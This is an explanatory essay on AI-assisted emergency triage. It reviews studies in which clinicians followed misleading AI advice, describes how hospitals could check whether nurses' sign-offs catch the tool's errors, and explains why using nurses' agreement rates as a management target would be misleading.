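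*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study that measured how well participants' ratings of concern separated patients who had emergencies from those who didn't. Participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means that they gave patients without emergencies higher ratings, on average, than patients with them. For example, if people without AI give emergency patients an average of 7 and the others 3, the gap is four points. A 100% fall removes that gap, and a 120% fall puts the patients without emergencies 0.8 points higher.

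The AI made some of its worst predictions on cases that participants found easy without it. Checking the AI's predictions independently should have worked best on those cases, but participants followed the misleading predictions. The highlighted data hardly helped, even when the data didn't support the prediction. Participants apparently couldn't tell reliably when the AI was wrong. The researchers don't think that participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

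In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) had 223 doctors and nurses make 1,338 decisions about whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from moisture. Tajima reports that correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct answer about tenfold, and incorrect advice made people less accurate. With a tenfold increase, someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 91% of the time. Longer work experience gave some protection against incorrect advice.

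Experience also helped radiologists, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
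|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are a reason to worry about triage, but they don't give an error rate for it. The participants were looking at images or charts, so they had little information that the supposed AI lacked. A triage nurse can see the patient, so she may well catch an error that shows in the patient's face or breathing, but miss one that depends on a subtle combination of readings. She also works faster than most people in experiments and has other patients waiting, which probably makes her check less.

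### When a sign-off is a real check

Hospitals and manufacturers say that nurses make the final decision. That decision protects patients only if nurses sometimes notice that the tool is wrong and can change the recommended level. Most hospitals with TriageGO let nurses change it by only one step, so they can't fully correct a larger error.

Agreement rates can be high when careful nurses use a good tool, but also when inattentive nurses use a poor one. The rate may not depend much on the tool's accuracy. In one of the speed-dating experiments that Tajima used, members of the public agreed with an AI in 64% of cases when it was right half the time, and in 66% when it was right 80% of the time. They may have had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was, so nurses who use a tool every day might be better at judging when to agree with it.

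It is more informative to look at which recommendations nurses override. In an invented example, a tool recommends levels for 1,000 patients in each of two departments and is wrong about 100 of them. Nurses correct the level whenever they override a wrong one, but introduce an error if they override one that was right.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
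| Overrides of right recommendations | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong final levels | 80 | 180 |

Nurses in the two departments agree with the tool equally often, but those in department A reduce the number of errors from the tool's 100 to 80, while those in department B increase it to 180. Department B would make fewer errors if its nurses accepted every recommendation. A hospital could distinguish the two cases by having clinicians assign levels to a sample of 50 patients whose recommendations were overridden, without seeing the nurse's level or the tool's. The clinicians would support about 30 of the overrides in department A and about 5 in department B. They would also need to review some patients whose recommendations were accepted, to estimate how many of the tool's errors the nurses missed.

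The Taiwanese overrides pass a rough version of this test. Nurses there accepted 97.5% of the program's levels and mostly overrode it where young children's vital signs were misleading. They were evidently alert to that fault, though they may have missed others.

Software can easily record how long a nurse takes to confirm a recommended level, but that time is hard to interpret. If she confirms it two seconds after it appears, she may not have thought about it, or she may have just examined the patient and already had the same level in mind. A long pause may only mean that somebody interrupted her. Comparing her times across patients is more useful. A nurse who is checking should usually take longer when the recommendation is surprising, such as level 4 for an elderly patient with chest pain, than when it is obvious. If she takes two seconds for both, she probably isn't checking. Taking longer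 doesn't prove that a check works, though, since the Ohio State participants made mistakes without any apparent lack of effort.

The most direct way to test whether nurses catch wrong recommendations is to include some deliberately. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on decisions about severely injured patients in which each participant received 12 treatment recommendations, nine correct and three deliberately incorrect. The researchers chose this balance to have enough errors to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. To make the errors realistic, they put them on borderline cases, where a real system might fail.

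A hospital shouldn't plant wrong recommendations for real patients, but it could do so in training with written or filmed cases. Cases on the borderline between levels 2 and 3 would be a natural choice. Thirty planted errors would give only a rough estimate of how often any one nurse catches them. If she caught half, her true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Pooling the results for a whole department would give a more precise estimate. Nurses in training also know they are being watched and have no queue, so they would probably catch more errors than they do at work. A poor result would therefore be stronger evidence than a good one.

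### Managing nurses by agreement rate

Agreement rates are cheap to collect and available immediately, whereas outcomes take days to appear and expert reviews cost money. Agreement rates were also somewhat related to performance at Yale, where nurses who often agreed with TriageGO generally outperformed the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than it. A manager could reasonably worry about a nurse who overrides far more often than colleagues on the same shifts. The nurse may be acting on weak doubts, or still applying the ESI definitions in a department that has replaced them. A sudden fall in agreement across a department may also be the first sign of a technical fault, such as a monitor that has stopped sending blood pressures.

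Raising a nurse's agreement rate would not necessarily make her better at triage, since the high-agreement nurses may have been more skilled to begin with. *What if AI ran ER triage?* quotes Taylor and colleagues as writing that "the retention of human decision-making is critical", which suggests they don't think nurses should always agree. A target for agreement rates would discourage good overrides along with bad ones, and the good ones are the reason for having a nurse check the level.

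Nurses could also meet a target for accepting recommendations without judging any better. They could accept levels they believed were wrong, or change what they entered until the software recommended the level they wanted. Changed entries would be hard to detect because nurses' entries also differ when no one is trying to manipulate the result. In the Canadian eTRIAGE study, two nurses assessing the same patient often got different suggestions because they had entered different information.

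Differences between nurses' monthly agreement rates mostly reflect chance and the shifts they work. A nurse who accepts 85% of recommendations over the long run and triages 200 patients a month will often have a monthly rate anywhere from 80% to 90% without changing anything. Patients also differ between shifts, and a nurse who sees more children or intoxicated patients may have more reason to override.

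The arguments against using agreement as a target are much stronger than the arguments for it, but agreement rates are useful for choosing which records to review. If a nurse agrees with the tool only 65% of the time, a senior colleague could reassess 20 of her overrides without knowing which level came from the nurse and which from the tool. If the colleague mostly agrees with the tool, the nurse needs some teaching. If the colleague mostly agrees with the nurse, the developers should see those cases, and so should nurses who accepted similar recommendations. Nurses who agree with the tool 99% of the time deserve the same review, although a dashboard built around agreement would not flag them.
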